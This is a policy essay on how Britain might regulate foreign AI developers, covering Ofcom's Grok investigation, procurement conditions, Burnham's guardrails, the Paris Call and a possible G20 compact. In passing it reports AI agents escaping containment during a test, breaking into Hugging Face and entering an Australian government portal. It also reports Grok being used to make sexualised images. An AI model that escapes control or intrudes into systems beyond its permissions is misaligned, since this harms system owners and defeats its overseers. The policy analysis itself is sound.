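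A "sovereign" data centre may be full of foreign chips. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* argues that the sudden loss of an American model in June was the whole case for sovereign AI, because anyone who rents AI from abroad leaves someone else in control of "the off switch". But the university hosts Isambard-AI, which runs on Nvidia chips. DSIT says Britain will not try to copy every part of the global supply chain and will build strength in the parts that matter most.

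That answer mostly deals with the danger the university describes, because Isambard-AI could keep running an open-weight model through a dispute with Washington. But buying from a British designer would not end the dependence on imported chips, because Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced ones. A Fractile chip would probably have to be made in Asia too.

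## What Britain can do about companies based abroad

Even if all of those investments succeed, foreign companies will build most of the leading models for years. Parliament can pass a law about what happens in a laboratory in San Francisco, but British inspectors cannot enter it, and American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign regulators. The law would work only on companies with something to lose in Britain, such as customers, contracts or staff.

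Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because their developers may have no British customers. Britain can prosecute someone in Leeds for misusing a downloaded model, or tell hospitals not to run it, but it has almost no power over the developer.

### Conditions on selling in Britain

Britain already sets rules for foreign companies that want British users. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If the service still breaks the rules, Ofcom can ask a court to cut it off from payment companies and advertisers, or to make internet providers block it.

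These powers work well only on companies that want to stay in Britain. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information, and the site brought in the checks. But the American message board 4chan refused to pay a £20,000 fine in 2025 and sued Ofcom in an American court.

A huge maximum fine is also less of a threat than it sounds. Suppose an AI company earns 3% of its revenue in Britain, roughly Britain's share of the world economy. A fine of 10% of worldwide revenue would cost it more than three years of British sales, so a company with few assets in the country might leave instead of paying. That would harm Britain too, because its hospitals and banks would lose the company's model.

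### The dispute over Grok

The dispute with Elon Musk's social network X is the best test so far of what these powers can do to an AI product. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress women in photographs. Ofcom opened an investigation in January, citing "deeply concerning reports" of this and of sexualised images of children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), which relays Deutsche Welle and the BBC. Ofcom wanted to know how X was protecting British users, while ministers wanted Grok to stop making the images.

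X first put the responsibility on its users, warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. It then limited image-making on the site to paying subscribers, which Downing Street called an insult to victims. In mid-January X announced that Grok's account on the site would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

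Narayan's claim at Imperial that the British position had prevailed is broadly fair, but Britain had help from Indonesia and Malaysia, which had blocked Grok, and from California's attorney general, who had opened his own investigation. The fix was also incomplete, since Reuters reporters still got Grok to produce sexualised images in some of their tests after the change. Ofcom also found a gap in its powers, because the Act covered what people shared on X but not necessarily what a chatbot made for one user in private.

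British enforcement was slow as well. Ofcom (2026) published its latest update on the Grok investigation on 14 October, nine months after opening it. British law still has some reach over foreign companies, since by that date X had begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content. X was responding faster, but Ofcom remained worried about that content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

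### Why a laboratory is harder to police

Anyone with an X account could see the images, so victims could complain and journalists could check whether the fix worked. Sharing such images was already a crime, and people could object to them without a scientific definition of acceptable risk. X could also disable the feature in one country and keep it in another, so it was fairly easy for the company to obey Britain.

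None of this was true of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Much of the evidence was in OpenAI's own records, and Britain had no rule on how a developer should contain an agent during a test. OpenAI also cannot contain its agents for Britain alone. A slower and safer way of testing would add costs across its whole business, so the British market would have to be worth a great deal to persuade OpenAI to adopt one.

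Even a complete ban on sales would leave most of the danger in place, because the company could keep training models and an escaped agent could still reach a British computer over the internet.

Britain could achieve more by requiring companies to share information as a condition of selling there. It could, for example, let a developer sell to British businesses only if the developer promised to report serious incidents wherever they happened, including in its own laboratories. A dishonest company might hide an incident, but it would then risk losing its British customers if a former employee or foreign regulator revealed it.

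### Contracts, offices and standards

A government contract has an advantage over a statute because the supplier agrees to its terms. A department could require a company to give AISI access to a model before it is used in public services, and to report any incident within 72 hours. If the company broke these terms, the department could withhold payment, end the contract or sue under English law.

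To use its buying power, the government has to be willing to walk away from a supplier, and departments can hardly do that with the American cloud services they already depend on. New contracts are a better place to start. The government would also need to apply the same terms to every supplier, or Washington would probably treat them as a trade barrier.

Britain has the most legal power over foreign companies when they have staff and offices in the country. A British court can order people in London to produce documents, and Parliament could let inspectors enter company offices. This matters most for Google DeepMind, which cannot easily move its London researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic also have staff in London.

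A duty that applied only to companies with British offices would put DeepMind at a disadvantage and give its rivals a reason to stay away. It would be fairer to apply the duty to every company that sells frontier models in Britain, and to enforce it through their British offices where they have them. DeepMind's American parent could still move sensitive work to California, so the records that inspectors in London wanted might be held there.

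Reports from staff in the British offices of foreign AI companies might be the cheapest way for Britain to learn what happens in those companies' laboratories abroad. British employment law already gives some protection to workers who report wrongdoing. If Parliament strengthened that protection for AI risks, an engineer in London could more safely tell AISI about a dangerous test in San Francisco.

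Shared technical standards, which AISI is helping to develop, work more slowly. Once several countries accept the same test of whether an agent is under control, a hospital in Britain, an insurer in Germany and a regulator in California can all ask for the results. A developer will then usually find it easier to run the test on every model than to argue with everyone who asks. But a company can ignore a standard until a customer or government insists on it.

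Britain can influence a foreign developer through agreements with that developer's government. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes. They agreed to share information about frontier risks, collaborate on standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This should give each country better information, but neither can give orders to OpenAI, and Britain would need agreements with the United States and China to control the leading developers.

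### Burnham's line in the sand

Burnham set out what he wanted from other countries on 30 November, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other Commons committees. Nations, he said, should rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
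2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

To explain the urgency, he also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Some of that rise may reflect victims getting better at recognising AI, but at least some of it is probably real.

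The guardrails are sensible but very loose. The third guardrail is the most concrete, because Burnham said the experts could "potentially" be embedded within the labs, much as Amodei had proposed. He did not say who would appoint them or what they could do if they found a problem. The first depends on what control means. An engineer who approves a thousand AI-written changes a day is formally in charge, but may not understand any of them. If companies are already using AI to build their next models, an agreement has to define how much human involvement is enough, or every company can claim to comply.

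The fourth guardrail could cause the most trouble. Burnham wanted developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", but they can't control who uses a model once its weights are published. Taken literally, his principle would rule out publishing the weights of any dangerous model. That may be right for the most capable models, but it would put Britain in conflict with French and Chinese developers, and with people who think open models would protect Britain if America cut it off.

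Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, though it is easier to agree with that than to let an inspector publish unwelcome findings.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called his principles "the start of a conversation", so some vagueness is understandable. He wants the conversation to end in a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. He first announced the plan in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He takes over the presidency at the Miami summit in December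 2026 and hosts the leaders in Manchester in November 2027.

A G20 president chooses the priorities, chairs the meetings and usually drafts the text, but cannot make anyone sign. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that the timetable could still change a lot. It also reports that Narayan was advising people to open a second bank account in case of attacks, so ministers were not relying on diplomacy alone.

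### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Three weeks before Burnham's statement, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments and AI companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Britain signed it, though early reports suggest otherwise. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six governments but not Britain, and the text remained open to new endorsements. The next day, the Dutch government published a list that adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

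This was a change for Britain, which had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an earlier AI summit in Paris in February 2025. France's position had also changed. On 21 September it stayed out of an appeal by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* ("Call to strengthen control of AI").

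The Paris Call is in some ways more specific than Burnham's guardrails. Developers that signed it promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, when the summer's incidents happened. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, so Britain is now committed internationally to closing one of the gaps that the Commons business committee found. The signatories recognised the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open-weight models but wanted to keep the benefits of open development, which is a softer position than Burnham took three weeks later.

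The promise on outside testing is weaker. Companies will support it "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which seems to let them carry on much as before. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Britain joined the declaration, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, which owns Britain's most important AI laboratory, did not.

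A few weeks later, in early December, Google did join Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in endorsing a British-led text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of the King's September meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises conferences on British and American relations, drafted the principles. Britain is evidently good at bringing companies together and finding wording they can all accept, though the commitment to a "human-centred approach" is easy to accept because it leaves the companies to decide what it requires.

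On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged countries to create a global AI safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) ("Guterres presses states to create a global framework within a year"). His deadline nearly coincides with the Manchester G20 summit. The two efforts could help each other if the G20 settled the main points among the countries that matter most and the UN opened them to everyone else. But reluctant governments could also use each forum as an excuse not to decide in the other.

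### The American objection

The US government has spent much of 2026 arguing against this kind of agreement. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global governance framework and told countries to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September the White House said it would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Later that month Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

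Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. But on the same occasion he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies to address concerns about AI, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in Macron's meeting without signing. Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) describes an administration divided over AI policy. So the United States seems firmly against new international institutions and cooperation with China, but less opposed to voluntary promises by companies.

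Burnham appeared to have noticed this. When he spoke of guardrails, he told MPs he was using "President Trump's phrase", and he proposed a compact without mentioning a new agency.

China may be easier to persuade in principle. It is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But China can accept oversight in general without agreeing to any specific measure, and it might object as strongly as any American company to foreign experts inside its laboratories.

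### What the G20 could agree

A binding treaty by November 2027 looks very unlikely. The G20 normally works by consensus, and it has no power to enforce what it agrees. The other members can go ahead without the United States, as they did when it boycotted the 2025 Johannesburg summit, but an AI agreement made that way would leave out most of the companies that worry Narayan. September's interruption to AISI's testing also showed that those companies will put a White House request ahead of British wishes.

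There are some reasons to hope for an agreement. The heads of the leading American laboratories want rules that bind their competitors, and they have far more influence in Washington than Burnham does. Rogue agents threaten American and Chinese computers as much as British ones. A serious incident in 2027 would be a terrible way to get an agreement, but it could change minds quickly.

Britain could also work through existing bodies, which would partly answer the American objection. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, makes recommendations that members put into their own banking rules. Its chair is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. According to Stan, he told G20 finance ministers around the start of September that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. If the board recommended that banks buy AI only from developers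 that report serious incidents, those developers would have a strong commercial reason to report them, wherever they were based.

The most achievable goal for Manchester is probably a promise by governments to warn each other. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours for days. By that September, governments had negotiated a convention requiring states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and both superpowers signed it. Governments did not have to agree on how to build reactors or create a new agency.

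A treaty on AI could require a government to warn another country as soon as it learned that an AI agent had entered systems there. Australia would have an obvious interest in such a rule after what happened to its government portal. The rule would work only if developers had to tell their own governments first, and the United States still has no national law that clearly requires this. California and New York could supply some of the information, but neither state can sign a treaty.
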